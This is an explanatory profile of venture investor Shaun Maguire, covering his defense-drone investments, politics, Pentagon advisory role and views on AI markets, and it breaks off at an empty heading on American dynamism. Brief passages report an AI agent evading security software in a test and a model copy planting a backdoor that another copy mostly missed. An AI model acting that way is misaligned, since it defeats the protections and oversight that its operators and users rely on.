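# Shaun Maguire on AI, defense technology and competition with China

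## Who is Shaun Maguire, and where has he stated his views?

Shaun Maguire (born 1985) is an American venture capitalist and a partner at Sequoia Capital, a Silicon Valley investment firm founded in 1972. He backs companies in AI, space and weapons, and he argues in public that the United States must build its own defense technology. He helped Donald Trump's team choose officials after the 2024 election, and he sits on an advisory board at the Pentagon.

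His outlook is close to techno-optimism, the view that faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and national strength, and that societies should rarely slow it. Many techno-optimists oppose AI safety regulation, laws that require AI developers to test for, report or prevent severe harm from their most capable models. One example is California's bill SB 1047. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended it in *In Support of SB 1047*, calling it "a first-of-its-kind AI safety regulation", though OpenAI, where he had worked, took a different position. Some opponents also argue that such laws would make America lose ground to China. Whether Maguire agrees is harder to establish than his reputation suggests, because he has written a lot about weapons and factories but very little about AI law.

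### Career and investments

Maguire has a doctorate in physics from Caltech and earlier degrees in mathematics, statistics and control theory, according to *Shaun Maguire*, his official biography from the Science, Technology and Innovation Board, the Pentagon panel on which he sits. His field was quantum gravity, the attempt to fit gravity and quantum mechanics into one theory. In *Shaun Maguire*, a first-person profile on Sequoia Capital's website, he recalls having a 1.8 grade average in tenth grade, getting an F in algebra and spending ten-hour days on hacker forums.

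Before finishing his doctorate, Maguire spent about two years as a contractor for DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds speculative military research. He worked in Afghanistan as a civilian for three months in 2012. That year he also co-founded Expanse, a cybersecurity company that found computers its customers had unknowingly left exposed to the internet. Many of those customers were in the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, so Maguire had sold technology to the American military well before he began funding others who do. Palo Alto Networks, a larger security company, bought Expanse in 2020 for $1.25 billion.

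By then he was an investor, having joined GV, Google's venture capital arm, in 2016. There he co-led investments in the payments company Stripe and the quantum computing company IonQ. Sequoia hired him in 2019. Maguire says that Patrick Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, took a reference call about him from a rival fund and then called Sequoia to say it should hire him instead.

Five of his investments matter most for his views on defense, China and AI. Z3 Project's *Shaun Maguire*, a short biography, lists all five among the deals he led. The Pentagon's biography is nearly identical but omits Neros, which makes battlefield drones. The years below are when Sequoia Capital first invested in each company, according to the firm.

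| Company | What it does | First backed |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Rockets and spacecraft | 2019 |
| X (formerly Twitter) | Social network | 2022 |
| Neros | Military drones with a US supply chain | 2023 |
| xAI | Foundation models | 2024 |
| Decart | AI-generated interactive video | 2024 |

Maguire's standing at Sequoia owes much to Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX and xAI and bought Twitter in 2022. Margaux MacColl's 2024 profile of Maguire for The Information was titled "The Musk Whisperer".

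The rest of his list is more varied than a reader of his posts might expect. It includes two more weapons companies, Mach Industries and the Israeli-founded Kela, and WireScreen, which traces corporate ownership and supply chains in China. He has also invested in Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory whose only declared product is a safe AI far more capable than people, and Irregular, which works on the security of advanced AI systems. These last two investments show that he will fund companies that advertise safety, but they are poor evidence of what he thinks legislators should do, since an investor in such companies can still oppose safety laws.

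Venture partners gain from success mainly through carried interest, a share of a fund's profit that is by convention about a fifth. A firm such as Sequoia raises most of its money from outside investors, including university endowments and foundations, and charges them a yearly fee. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for a tenth of a young company that later becomes worth $5 billion. If the fund still owns a tenth, its stake is worth $500 million, its profit is $490 million, and the partners' fifth is $98 million. In practice, later investors dilute the stake, and losses elsewhere in the fund are usually deducted before the partners take their share. Sequoia does not publish how its partners divide that share, so outsiders cannot calculate Maguire's. It may well be large, because Sequoia Capital lists SpaceX as having gone public and both X and xAI as acquired, and such events can turn paper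 gains into money.

Sequoia as a whole has since moved in his direction. In August 2026 it committed $10 billion, the biggest bet in its history, to AI and to bringing manufacturing, defense and energy production back to America, Dina (2026) reported in *Sequoia Capital is putting $10bn behind AI and ‘reindustrialization’*. Its new heads, Alfred Lin and Pat Grady, have also halved the number of general partners in a year, Colliander (2026) reported in *Sequoia halverar antalet partners*, citing the Financial Times.

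Maguire says Washington should buy more American drones, a policy that would make his firm, and very probably Maguire himself, richer. His argument could still be right, and he may have chosen the investments because he already believed it. But his conviction is not independent evidence that the policy is sound.

### Links to government

Maguire voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and says he voted for nobody in 2020. On May 30, 2024, minutes after a New York jury found Trump guilty of 34 felony counts, he announced on X that he was giving Trump $300,000, according to Business Insider's *A Sequoia partner announced he's backing Donald Trump following his felony conviction* (2024). "The timing isn't a coincidence," he wrote. His politics had shifted gradually. The Hill found in campaign finance records that he was still giving to Democrats in lower-level races during the 2020 cycle.

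He explained the donation in a long essay, which the news platform Nordot carried as *I just donated $300k to Trump*. He must have drafted it before the verdict, because he writes of a conviction as "a real chance". Foreign policy comes first among his reasons. He writes that on August 16, 2021, he knew he could never support Joe Biden. That day, Afghans fell to their deaths from American aircraft leaving Kabul, an airport he had flown out of every week in 2012. He thought the withdrawal was both shameful and a strategic blunder. America gave up Bagram, an air base a short flight from both China and Iran, and he believed 50,000 troops could have held it for fifty years or more. He argues that visible American weakness invited Russia's invasion of Ukraine and Iran's attacks through its allies, and he faults Biden for driving Israel and Saudi Arabia away.

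The other main reason is the legal cases against Trump, which he regards as a political use of the courts. He writes that a recording of Trump boasting about grabbing women still bothers him, but he considers the treatment of Trump in the courts ten times worse and ten times more dangerous to democracy. He disagrees with the Republicans on abortion. He also expected to lose friends and some business over the announcement, which is evidence that he didn't donate simply to buy access.

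In December 2024, Schleifer, Haberman and Swan reported in *The Silicon Valley billionaires steering Trump’s transition*, published in The New York Times, that Maguire was advising Trump on appointments to the intelligence agencies and had interviewed candidates for senior jobs at the Defense Department. He was one of about a dozen Musk allies serving as unofficial advisers. The group as a whole was pressing for lighter regulation of AI and cryptocurrency, but the reporters, who relied mostly on anonymous participants, did not attribute that demand to Maguire in particular.

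Maguire now has a more formal role as a member of the Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, formed the board by merging the Defense Science Board and the Defense Innovation Board. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, set it up, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. On May 27, 2026, the department announced a second round of appointments and published the full list of 33 members, including Maguire. The list does not show who was appointed in which round, so it confirms only that he was a member by that date.

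The Science, Technology and Innovation Board filed its charter in February 2026. Members serve terms of one to four years, subject to annual renewal, and receive travel costs but no pay. The board lapses after two years unless the department renews it. Its subjects include manufacturing and Pentagon purchasing, which both bear on Neros and SpaceX. The charter forbids the board to advise on individual purchases, requires members to deliberate free of conflicts of interest, and makes appointees complete any financial disclosure that federal ethics rules require. These restrictions would stop Maguire from steering a particular contract toward a company he has backed. They leave more room for general advice that would help all such companies, such as urging the Pentagon to buy faster and from newer firms.

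### Where his views are on record

Maguire has stated his views in several forms, some more reliable as evidence than others. The most carefully considered are the signed essays that Sequoia publishes when it announces an investment. These are first-hand, but they also advertise the company receiving the investment and appear under Sequoia's name as well as his. The Trump essay is also first-hand, and in a closing note he states that the views are his own and not his employer's.

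In that essay, as elsewhere when he writes about security, Maguire weakens his case by making claims that readers cannot check. He bases them on his own experience, saying that he held a Top Secret clearance for about seven years and worked in information warfare. He believes, for example, that there was "extreme election interference" in 2020, but he concedes that no public evidence shows it, adding "There's things I can't say." American courts and election-security officials found no fraud on a scale that could have changed the result. His time at DARPA and Expanse qualifies him to speak about how the military uses technology, but it is not a substitute for evidence.

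Interviews with Maguire are first-hand sources only where a recording or transcript exists, and many circulate as summaries. In October 2025, he appeared on the technology talk show TBPN to discuss two new Sequoia funds, worth $750 million and $200 million. According to TBPN Digest's *Shaun Maguire on Sequoia's new $950M funds, defense tech timing* (2025), a machine-written summary, he expects space infrastructure to grow as SpaceX's Starship rocket makes launches cheaper, but thinks companies entering the field now may be too early because engineers have not solved how to shed heat and survive radiation in orbit. Such a summary is good enough to show which topics he discussed, but it is a weak basis for quoting him or judging how firmly he holds a view.

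Maguire has also stated his views on X, where he has at times posted several times a day. The posts are in his own words and often give his first reaction to an event, so they are more useful for dating an opinion than for learning its details. He has deleted some, and others survive mainly in news reports, without the exchange in which he wrote them.

Most criticism of Maguire by name concerns his posts on subjects other than AI, defense technology and China. In July 2025 he wrote that Zohran Mamdani, then a candidate for mayor of New York, "comes from a culture that lies about everything." Fortune's *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia's steward* (2025) cites a Financial Times report that Sequoia's chief operating officer, Sumaiya Balbale, later resigned over Maguire's posts. Roelof Botha, who then led the firm, defended him in an interview with TechCrunch. TechCrunch and Fast Company reported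 that in December 2025 Maguire wrongly identified a Palestinian student as the gunman in a shooting at Brown University, and deleted the posts after the authorities named another man.

Maguire appears to have published no long statement on AI policy, though he posts so much that this is hard to confirm, and he may have made a short remark that no journalist has picked up. In a passage on domestic policy in the essay on Nordot, he objects to Democratic efforts to regulate technology, "especially open-source AI and crypto", arguing that such rules encourage the most able founders and engineers to set up abroad.

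This one sentence is a direct objection to AI regulation. "Open-source AI" in such complaints usually means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Maguire worries that talented people will leave the country. He doesn't name a bill, or say whether he would object to a law that only required the largest developers to test their models for severe harm, or whether he would accept rules that exempted open models. He mentions China several times in the essay, including when discussing Bagram and Huawei's telephone networks, but never says it would gain if America regulated AI.

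## Why does he think America must build its own defense technology?

Maguire believes that cheap drones have changed war, that China makes them on a scale America can't match, and that the United States therefore needs its own factories and suppliers.

He makes the case most fully in Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Neros*, a 2024 essay announcing an investment in a drone company. Two former teenage racing pilots, Soren Monroe-Anderson and Olaf Hichwa, founded the company in 2023. The essay is Sequoia's, but Maguire led the investment and, like the essay's narrator, was in Afghanistan in 2012, so it is fair to treat the argument as his.

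Neros's main product, the Archer, is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot flies using live video from its camera. According to Sacra's company profile *Neros*, it carries 4.5 pounds, usually of explosives, up to 12 miles and is destroyed when it hits its target.

### The lesson he draws from Ukraine

Maguire calls drones "a foundational technology for the future of warfare" and argues that America needs a new generation of them from "a fully American supply chain." The drones he saw in Afghanistan were large fixed-wing aircraft, but Ukraine has held off Russia partly with small quadcopters that attack, scout and clear mines. He writes that China owns 85% of the world's drone manufacturing capacity. Under Replicator, a Pentagon program to field cheap autonomous systems quickly, large American contractors would produce thousands of drones, while Ukraine would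 use an estimated 2.5 million in 2024 alone.

The comparison with Ukraine is striking but loose, because it sets one peacetime purchasing program against everything a country uses up in a year of full-scale land war. America also may not need the same weapon in the same numbers against China, since a war over Taiwan would be fought largely at sea and in the air. Monroe-Anderson concedes part of this in TBPN's *Kushner and Iger Buy The Lakers, Grok 4.6 Launch, NVIDIA Nemotron* (August 12, 2026). According to a machine transcript of the episode, he says the Navy and Air Force want fewer Archers because the drone suits ground troops striking within about 20 kilometers. The Marines do train with it near Okinawa, so at least one service sees a use for it in the Pacific.

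Maguire's argument also depends on a premise he leaves out of the essay, that China might stop selling. Sacra reports that Ukraine and Russia each build more than a million drones a year, mainly from imported Chinese components. Both have kept fighting despite this dependence because China has kept supplying them. America could hardly expect the same in a war against China, and Beijing had already sanctioned Neros twice by March 2025. This seems to me the strongest part of the case, but it only supports buying from anywhere except China, not making everything in America.

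Maguire repeated the central point under his own name in a March 2025 Neros press release, reprinted in UAS Vision's *Neros Raises $35M Series A to Accelerate American Drone Manufacturing*, saying that with FPV drones "it was clear that China had a headstart and a scale ..." In the same release, Monroe-Anderson asked for parts from "an allied supply chain", a looser standard than the "fully American" one in Sequoia's essay.

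### How much Neros makes, and who buys it

In March 2025 Neros said it was making over 1,000 drones a month. That is about 12,000 a year, or 0.5% of what Maguire expected Ukraine to use in 2024. By November 2025 the company claimed to be making 2,500 a month, according to TBPN Digest's *Neros Technologies raises $75M Series B to scale FPV drone production* (2025), though DroneXL (2026), a trade site, put that month's output nearer 2,000. In August 2026 Monroe-Anderson said the company was making about 1,200 a week.

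| Date | Output | Yearly rate | Share of 2.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 1,000 a month | 12,000 | 0.5% |
| November 2025 | 2,000 to 2,500 a month | 24,000 to 30,000 | 1.0% to 1.2% |
| August 2026 | 1,200 a week | 62,400 | 2.5% |
| Target for end of 2026 | 10,000 a month | 120,000 | 4.8% |
| Target for 2028 | 1 million a year | 1,000,000 | 40% |

Neros's output grew about fivefold in 17 months, which is fast for any manufacturer. It must grow another sixteenfold to reach the company's 2028 target. For comparison, TechRadar's *US startup founded by former teenage drone racers* cites a 2025 estimate that all American drone makers together could produce about 100,000 a year.

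A factory of that size also needs customers. In June 2026 the Army awarded Neros a five-year contract worth up to $500 million. DroneXL points out that the contract has no stated minimum and that the first order was for thousands of drones. An Archer costs about $2,000 on its own, or $5,000 with a warhead and support equipment. Over the five years, the full $500 million would buy 50,000 bare aircraft a year, a twentieth of what Neros plans to make, or 20,000 complete systems a year.

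Other orders are firmer. *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Pentagon ordered 14,000 drones from Neros after military tests in August 2026. The order came through Drone Dominance, a competition in which companies with higher scores receive larger orders. Neros came first in the close-quarters tests and third in long-range strikes. The Pentagon also moved orders for 800 drones to Neros from competitors that had missed production deadlines. Army officials want to raise yearly purchases of small drones from about 50,000 to at least a million, which would keep the new factory busy, but they have not yet placed orders on that scale.

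On TBPN in August 2026, Maguire predicted that owners of data centers and oil rigs, not just armies, would have to buy interceptors, which are drones that chase down other drones. Neros is developing one called Bandit. Recent fighting gives his prediction some support. Fortune (2026) reported that Iran has used cheap Chinese drones to kill American service members. American forces have been shooting drones down with missiles that reportedly cost $4 million each. For the price of one missile, the Army could buy 800 complete Archer systems. This doesn't show that drones are the best defense against drones, and the Fortune article is mainly about a competing system, Bullfrog, which fits on the back of a pickup truck.

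### Chinese motors and a federal loan

For some time, Neros itself fell short of the standard in Sequoia's essay. In March 2025 it was still buying motors from China, as most American drone makers were, because no government rule required them to stop, according to TBPN Digest's *Neros Technologies raises $35M Series A to scale American drone manufacturing* (2025). It had already redesigned its radios and flight electronics from the chip level up to get onto the Pentagon's list of approved drones.

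By November 2025 Neros said it made all its systems "without China-made components," which implies that the motors had changed within eight months. In August 2026 Monroe-Anderson said Neros was buying neodymium, the metal in the motors' magnets, from outside China and having it processed elsewhere. He said it was also working with several motor makers, at least one of them American. If he is right, Neros no longer depends on China but still relies on foreign suppliers.

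The government has offered to help pay for the rest. On November 2, 2026, the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies that matter for national security, announced a conditional commitment to lend Neros up to $450 million (Newsroom America, *Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital Offers Up to $450 Million Loan*, 2026). The money would expand production of drones and their parts, including motors, batteries, radios and sensors, and Neros would sell parts to other American and allied manufacturers. Neros is adding $165 million in equity, bringing the project to $615 million (Comoglio, *Neros Signs Up to $450M Conditional OSC Loan to Expand Drone Output*, 2026). Neros must meet financial, legal and technical conditions before it can borrow.

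DroneXL's Haye Kesteloo takes seriously the objection that the loan shows Neros can't survive without help. He lists an executive order, a Pentagon directive, tariffs and restrictions on Chinese drones that all pushed money toward companies like Neros. "Nobody was building a $2.5 billion FPV manufacturer in 2019," he writes. He still thinks Neros earned its orders, because its founders went to Kyiv to learn before the Pentagon would meet them and avoided Chinese parts before any rule required it. He also separates buying American drones from banning those of DJI, the Chinese market leader, two policies that people often defend together. He argues that the purchases help Neros but a ban doesn't, because DJI doesn't sell attack drones, and that a ban takes affordable equipment away from American surveyors and rescue services.

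I think the subsidy is compatible with Maguire's argument and may even follow from it. If Chinese parts are cheaper and the whole country bears the risk of losing them, private buyers will spend too little on alternatives. Taxpayers then have to decide how much protection against that risk is worth, and Maguire doesn't give a figure in his essay.

### Missile defense, Israel and disinformation

Two other Sequoia essays extend the argument beyond drones, though Maguire's part in them is less clear. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Mach Industries* (2023) announces what it calls the firm's first investment in a hardware defense company. The essay uses "we" and mentions "Shaun" in the third person, recalling that he was in the command room when DARPA flew an experimental hypersonic aircraft, which maneuvers at more than five times the speed of sound. That experience convinced Sequoia that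 America must develop defenses against hypersonic missiles, a danger it thinks most civilians underestimate. Mach's approach was to run drones and other weapons on hydrogen, which soldiers could make in the field. The essay has little on how hydrogen-powered weapons would stop hypersonic missiles, so it is better evidence of what worried Sequoia than of a solution.

Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Kela* complicates the idea that the weapons must be American. Kela is an Israeli company whose software combines data from cameras, drones and other sensors, at first to protect Israel's borders. The essay presents Israel as a future supplier to NATO and the United States. It argues that a nation's industry used to determine its military power, and that if technology comes to matter as much as industry did, Israel can become a major arms exporter despite its size. This essay, too, is written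 as "we at Sequoia", and 20VC (2025), a venture capital podcast, credits Maguire's colleague David Cahn with leading the investment. Still, Maguire counts Kela among his own companies, so he presumably has no objection to buying weapons technology from a close ally.

His other public remarks about China are brief. At a defense conference in Tel Aviv, he named China, Iran and Qatar as leading sources of disinformation against Israel, according to CTech's *Sequoia’s Shaun Maguire says Israel risks losing “a war it can’t see”*. He traced the campaign to the KGB in 1968 and urged Israel to plan its own influence operations, including offensive ones, over ten to twenty years. The only example in the article is Al Jazeera, the Qatari broadcaster. It includes no evidence about China's role, so the remark adds little to his case based on factories and drones.

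### Which companies should do the work

Maguire expects a small number of companies, rather than hundreds of startups, to rebuild American defense. In May 2025 he predicted that only about ten companies across America, Europe and Israel would become worth more than $10 billion, with a few passing $100 billion, according to TBPN Digest's *Shaun Maguire on why foundation model companies are the new operating systems* (2025). That page is a machine-written summary, but the August 2026 transcript confirms the general idea. In it, he guesses that if this decade produces ten very successful defense companies, seven of them already exist.

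Maguire expects the winners to be vertically integrated companies, which make most of their products' parts in-house instead of buying them from suppliers. Boeing and Lockheed Martin subcontract so much of their work that their shareholders get only part of the value. A company that makes its own parts keeps more of the profit, and Maguire compares such companies to Tesla and the older contractors to General Motors. It also knows where its parts come from, so the investment and security arguments both favor vertical integration.

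Ten dominant companies would be good for their owners, but a country at war wants spare suppliers in case one fails, and a drone maker may not want to buy its motors from a competitor. China's advantage comes partly from Shenzhen, where thousands of specialized suppliers work close together. Monroe-Anderson has said he wants El Segundo, the Los Angeles suburb where Neros began, to become the American equivalent. Neros's plan to sell parts to its rivals, which the federal loan would support, is a sensible compromise between a few dominant companies and a network of specialized suppliers.

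Maguire cares more about whether government spending is steady than how large it is. Asked in May 2025 about $500 million set aside for autonomous systems, he replied that predictable growth over a decade matters more than any single year's sum, and that $500 million one year followed by nothing the next kills companies. He learned this when his cybersecurity company won a $10.5 million government contract and sequestration, a round of automatic federal spending cuts, reduced the payment to about $6.3 million. The case for steady spending is one of his better arguments, because a factory takes years to pay for itself and its owner can't sensibly borrow against orders that may be cancelled.

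He also accepts that America doesn't need to make everything itself. In the same interview he praised Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, for distinguishing industries critical enough to bring back to the United States from those that can safely be left to allies. This is a more careful position than the one in the Neros essay, which refers to a "fully American supply chain."

By October 2025 Maguire thought the best time to invest in defense startups had largely passed, because everyone now agreed with him and prices were high. TBPN Digest summarizes him as saying that Sequoia made three or four such investments within six to twelve months of Russia's February 2022 invasion, naming Neros, Kela and the drone maker Stark. That timing can't be right for at least two of them, since Neros began in mid-2023 and Sequoia's own essay places the Kela deal after a trip to Israel in April 2024.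 Either Maguire was speaking loosely or the software garbled what he said. In August 2026 he said he was "more in the growth mindset", preferring larger investments in companies that are already delivering. Sequoia had just co-led a $250 million round that valued Neros at $2.5 billion, about three times its value nine months earlier.

### Is he talking his own book?

Critics of venture-backed weapons worry that investors who profit from weapons sales will help define the threats those weapons are meant to meet. A venture fund needs a few very large successes within about a decade, and Sequoia aims to return at least ten times its investors' money. A weapons company can grow that fast only if governments buy much more, so its backers profit when officials believe that danger is near and that new companies are the answer. Maguire has praised Neros in its press releases, and he belongs to a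 Pentagon advisory board. Emil Michael, the official who set up that board, publicly welcomed the Neros loan. There is no evidence that Maguire had any part in the loan.

Maguire's defenders can fairly point out that Neros won its largest recent drone order in scored field tests and was supplying Ukraine before the advisory board existed. The same Pentagon office has also promised more to a competitor, up to $820 million for Performance Drone Works, as announced in the Department of War's *The Office of Strategic Capital Signs $820 Million Conditional Loan Commitment*. That makes personal favoritism a poor explanation for the Neros loan. But a fair contest only determines which company gets the money, not whether the Pentagon should buy 300,000 cheap drones in the first place, and investors now advise it on that kind of question.

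His market predictions deserve the same caution. Trae Stephens, a co-founder of the weapons company Anduril and a partner at the venture firm Founders Fund, also expects few winners. He told Lazarus (2026) that investors are pricing startups as if there will be 20 Andurils, and said, "There will be a couple of new credible players." Both men may be right, but they own stakes in likely winners and would benefit if investors stopped funding newcomers.

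Sequoia is awkwardly placed to make this argument because of its history in China. It opened a Chinese arm in 2005, which became one of the country's most successful investors and backed both ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and DJI, the company whose dominance Neros hopes to challenge. The American and Chinese partnerships shared a name and some of their profits until Sequoia announced in June 2023 that it would split into three independent firms. The Chinese firm is now called HongShan. Maguire joined Sequoia in 2019, so he spent about four years at a firm that was profiting from Chinese technology. This history doesn't refute his argument, but it does suggest that Sequoia's patriotism is fairly recent, since the firm first invested in weapons hardware in the year of the split. A firm that wants to sell to the Pentagon also has commercial reasons to shed its Chinese connections.

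### How much should the drones decide?

The newest Archer can steer itself for the last few hundred meters to a target its operator has chosen. Neros added this because jamming is heaviest near the target, where most FPV drones are lost. In an August 2026 release on VCAonline, Neros said it was also building its newest models with the computing power for "multi-asset control (often termed 'swarming')". In its March 2025 release, it described fully autonomous swarms as its eventual aim.

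Opponents of autonomous weapons object that human control weakens at each of these steps. Once the radio link is gone, an operator can't call off an attack if a child walks into view. With a swarm, one person may have to approve targets faster than anyone can judge them. If the software chooses wrongly, it is unclear who should answer for the deaths. Low cost makes these problems worse by letting more armies, and eventually more militias, own such weapons.

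Supporters reply that a jammed drone with no guidance may crash anywhere, so a guided drone that reaches its chosen target could kill fewer bystanders. They add that Russia and China will build these systems whatever America does, and that interceptors such as Bandit raise fewer moral problems because they attack machines. The first reply works for terminal guidance, where a person still picks the target. It doesn't justify letting software pick, and an opponent's willingness to do so is more a reason to prepare defenses than to copy it. None of the three Sequoia essays discusses where the limit should be.

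## What does he expect from AI, and how close is he to e/acc and American dynamism?

Maguire expects AI, like the weapons business, to make a few companies very large. In May 2025 he predicted that the developers of foundation models, the large, broadly trained AI models that others build products on, would earn far more than investors then expected. According to TBPN Digest's summary, he compared these models to operating systems. People stay with Windows or iOS because the programs they need run there, so Microsoft and Apple profit from what others build. Model companies would also be protected from competition, as cloud computing firms are, because any rival would need enormous sums for chips and data centers. He named xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic as likely winners.

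He expected open-weight models to end up like Linux, the free operating system, which has more installations than its commercial rivals but earns far less. He cited Red Hat, which sells support for Linux, as an example of what an open-model company could hope for. IBM bought Red Hat for $34 billion in 2019, when Microsoft was worth about $1 trillion.

The capital half of this argument is stronger than the operating-system half. Moving a program from Windows to a Mac can mean rewriting much of it, but a company that rents an AI model over the internet can often switch to another by changing a few lines of code and testing the result. The Linux comparison also leaves out companies that grew rich on Linux without owning it, such as Amazon, which rents out servers that run it, and Google, which built Android on it. Open models could earn their makers very little and still reduce the profits of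 OpenAI and Anthropic, with the money going to whoever runs the models for customers.

### Chinese open models since 2025

By July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of AI systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter attracts developers who like to try different models, so its rankings probably overstate these models' share of all AI use. But the newsletter Newcomer found that Chinese open models had become the default for startups around the world, while Meta had pulled back from its own open-source plans.

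Maguire's claim was about money, so heavy use of open models doesn't refute it. An investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, and Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. Suppose 95 queries go to an open model at $1 each and five go to a closed model at $50 each. The closed model still accounts for $250 of the $345 spent, or 72%. If its price is only $10 per query, its share falls to 34%. His prediction therefore depends on how much more customers will pay for the best model.

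That premium looks less secure than it did in 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivaled the leading American models on important general benchmarks. These are different measures, but a lead of only months forces American labs to keep spending to maintain it. *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*, an article in the technology newsletter Stratechery, still predicts that the frontier labs will be fine, and argues that America should enable open alternatives of its own.

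Two of Maguire's colleagues are more worried. In *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Meyer and Buhler (2026) cite an estimate that Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 69% of new adaptations of open models in February 2026, up from 1% two years earlier. They blame part of this on distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. American labs forbid customers to use their models this way, but Chinese labs allegedly do it anyway. Western companies can then lawfully learn from the Chinese models, and so regain some of the capability that came from American ones.

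Meyer and Buhler concede that nobody can take back a model a company has already downloaded. They worry about the next version, because Chinese authorities have reportedly discussed restricting foreign access to advanced models. They add that having a model's weights doesn't prove it has no hidden backdoor. They propose that American labs sell audited training rights to verified Western and allied companies, with a delay and with the most dangerous biological and cyber abilities held back. If the labs won't do this voluntarily, Washington could make it a condition of major federal AI contracts. That would be a considerable government intervention, and it could help Sequoia's startups while somewhat hurting the labs it also owns shares in.

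Their essay is compatible with Maguire's Linux comparison, because a country can depend heavily on software that earns its makers little. His argument about drone parts seems to apply here, since in both cases China could cut off future supplies. He doesn't appear to have made that connection in public.

Some of his own investments are bets that smaller spenders can also win. He led a $21 million seed round in Decart, which hoped to compete with xAI and OpenAI and told The Information that its video model was more than ten times as efficient as OpenAI's Sora. In Sourcery's *AI vs Humans* (2026), a podcast interview, he explained why he had backed Harmonic, which trains AI to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check, giving the model feedback on whether each proof is right. According to the interviewer's notes, Harmonic reached the level of far larger labs for a fraction of the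 money. An investor can sensibly hold both kinds of company, but if Decart and Harmonic succeed, capital will have protected the biggest AI companies less than Maguire predicted.

### His forecasts

By March 2026 Maguire was more interested in hardware than in software. TBPN Digest's *Sequoia's Shaun Maguire* (2026) summarizes an interview in which he said that Sequoia made nearly all its returns from hardware in its first 25 years and that software dominated the next 25. He expects hardware to dominate the 25 after that. He had sent a "hardware manifesto" making this case to roughly 100 people about three and a half years earlier, before ChatGPT made AI fashionable.

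His reason is that he expects digital intelligence, AI that works on a screen, to become abundant about ten years before physical intelligence, AI that moves things in the world. In the meantime, he expects software companies to have to cut their margins and good hardware to stay scarce. This fits awkwardly with his earlier forecast for model companies, which sell digital intelligence. They could avoid cutting their margins if their data centers are as hard to copy as he believes, but the summary doesn't record whether he sees it that way.

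| Forecast | When he made it | When he expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI video has a consumer breakthrough like ChatGPT's | March 2026 | By March 2027 |
| The public sees robots as transformative | March 2026 | About 2029 |
| Factories on the Moon launch cargo with an electromagnetic "mass driver" | March 2026 | 2041 to 2051 |
| Coding becomes like arithmetic, good mental training but not a main human activity | October 2025 | No date |

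He has a financial stake in several of these outcomes, including AI video, through Decart, and anything that needs cheap rocket launches, through SpaceX. The coding forecast was the safest. He advised future founders to study pure mathematics or physics, or to skip formal education and learn to make deals, according to TBPN Digest's *Shaun Maguire on Sequoia's new $950M funds* (2025).

He was more cautious about data centers in orbit, although SpaceX would probably launch them. After more than a decade of thinking about the idea, he still worries about heat and radiation. Air or water can cool computers on Earth, but in a vacuum heat can leave only as infrared radiation. A panel at 27°C gives off at most about 460 watts per square meter from each side, so a 100-megawatt data center would need roughly 110,000 square meters of two-sided panel, about 15 soccer fields, before counting the heat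 that sunlight adds. In March 2026 he listed orbital data centers among the technologies that could support large new companies, but he expected investors to lose a lot of money along the way.

### Where he sees danger

Maguire takes at least one danger from AI seriously. He and Dean Meyer wrote Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, a 2025 essay about a company that tests new AI models by attacking them before release. At an early meeting, one of Irregular's founders showed Sequoia an AI agent getting past a computer's security software on its own in a test environment. The essay praises Irregular for setting safety standards and for research that is "guiding policy across Europe." Maguire and Meyer value testing before release, but they don't discuss whether governments should require it.

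In August 2026 he went further, telling Forlini (2026) that "agentic AI gives attackers a structural speed advantage" (*Corma raises $60 million from Sequoia*). Corma trains models to defend computer networks. In its own simulations, one copy of a model planted a backdoor, and an identical copy failed to find it 78% of the time. Sequoia wrote in an unsigned post, *Partnering with Corma*, that the danger grows "with every new model release."

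A strict techno-optimist might still agree with all this, because Sequoia's remedy is another AI company. Corma also has the advantage of owning its model's weights, which frees it from the limits that closed labs place on cybersecurity work, though those limits exist partly to stop attackers. Maguire's recorded worries are about hackers and bad investments, and he seems not to have given a detailed view on whether people could lose control of very capable AI.

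### What e/acc claims

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. A Twitter user calling himself Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had led work on quantum machine learning at Google X and later founded the computing startup Extropic. The investor Joe Lonsdale, who interviewed him for *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, describes e/acc as a response to "degrowth" and to people who expect AI to end in doom.

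Verdon, writing as beff, set out the theory in July 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He starts from the contested idea in physics that matter tends to organize itself in ways that capture more energy and turn it into entropy. In his account, life does this by replicating, and intelligence helps it find more energy. He treats capitalism as a form of intelligence because markets move resources toward whatever helps civilization grow. He concludes that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed up the process.

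His case against regulation uses his own version of Ronald Fisher's theorem in genetics, which states that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variation in fitness within it. He infers that societies need many competing experiments and that central control suppresses them. He also thinks officials understand too little of a chaotic economy to steer it, so he concludes that governments should let the free market find uses for new technology. Beff doesn't insist that humans remain in charge, or even remain biological. He writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life."

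Officials' ignorance is a familiar and respectable argument for markets, but the physics adds little to it. Even if the universe favors whatever uses the most energy, we can't conclude from that what people ought to want. A reader made this objection under the essay by imagining a doctor who declines to treat cancer because the disease is the will of the universe. Fitness in Fisher's theorem means success in reproducing, and a harmful technology can spread as easily as a useful one.

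### What American dynamism claims

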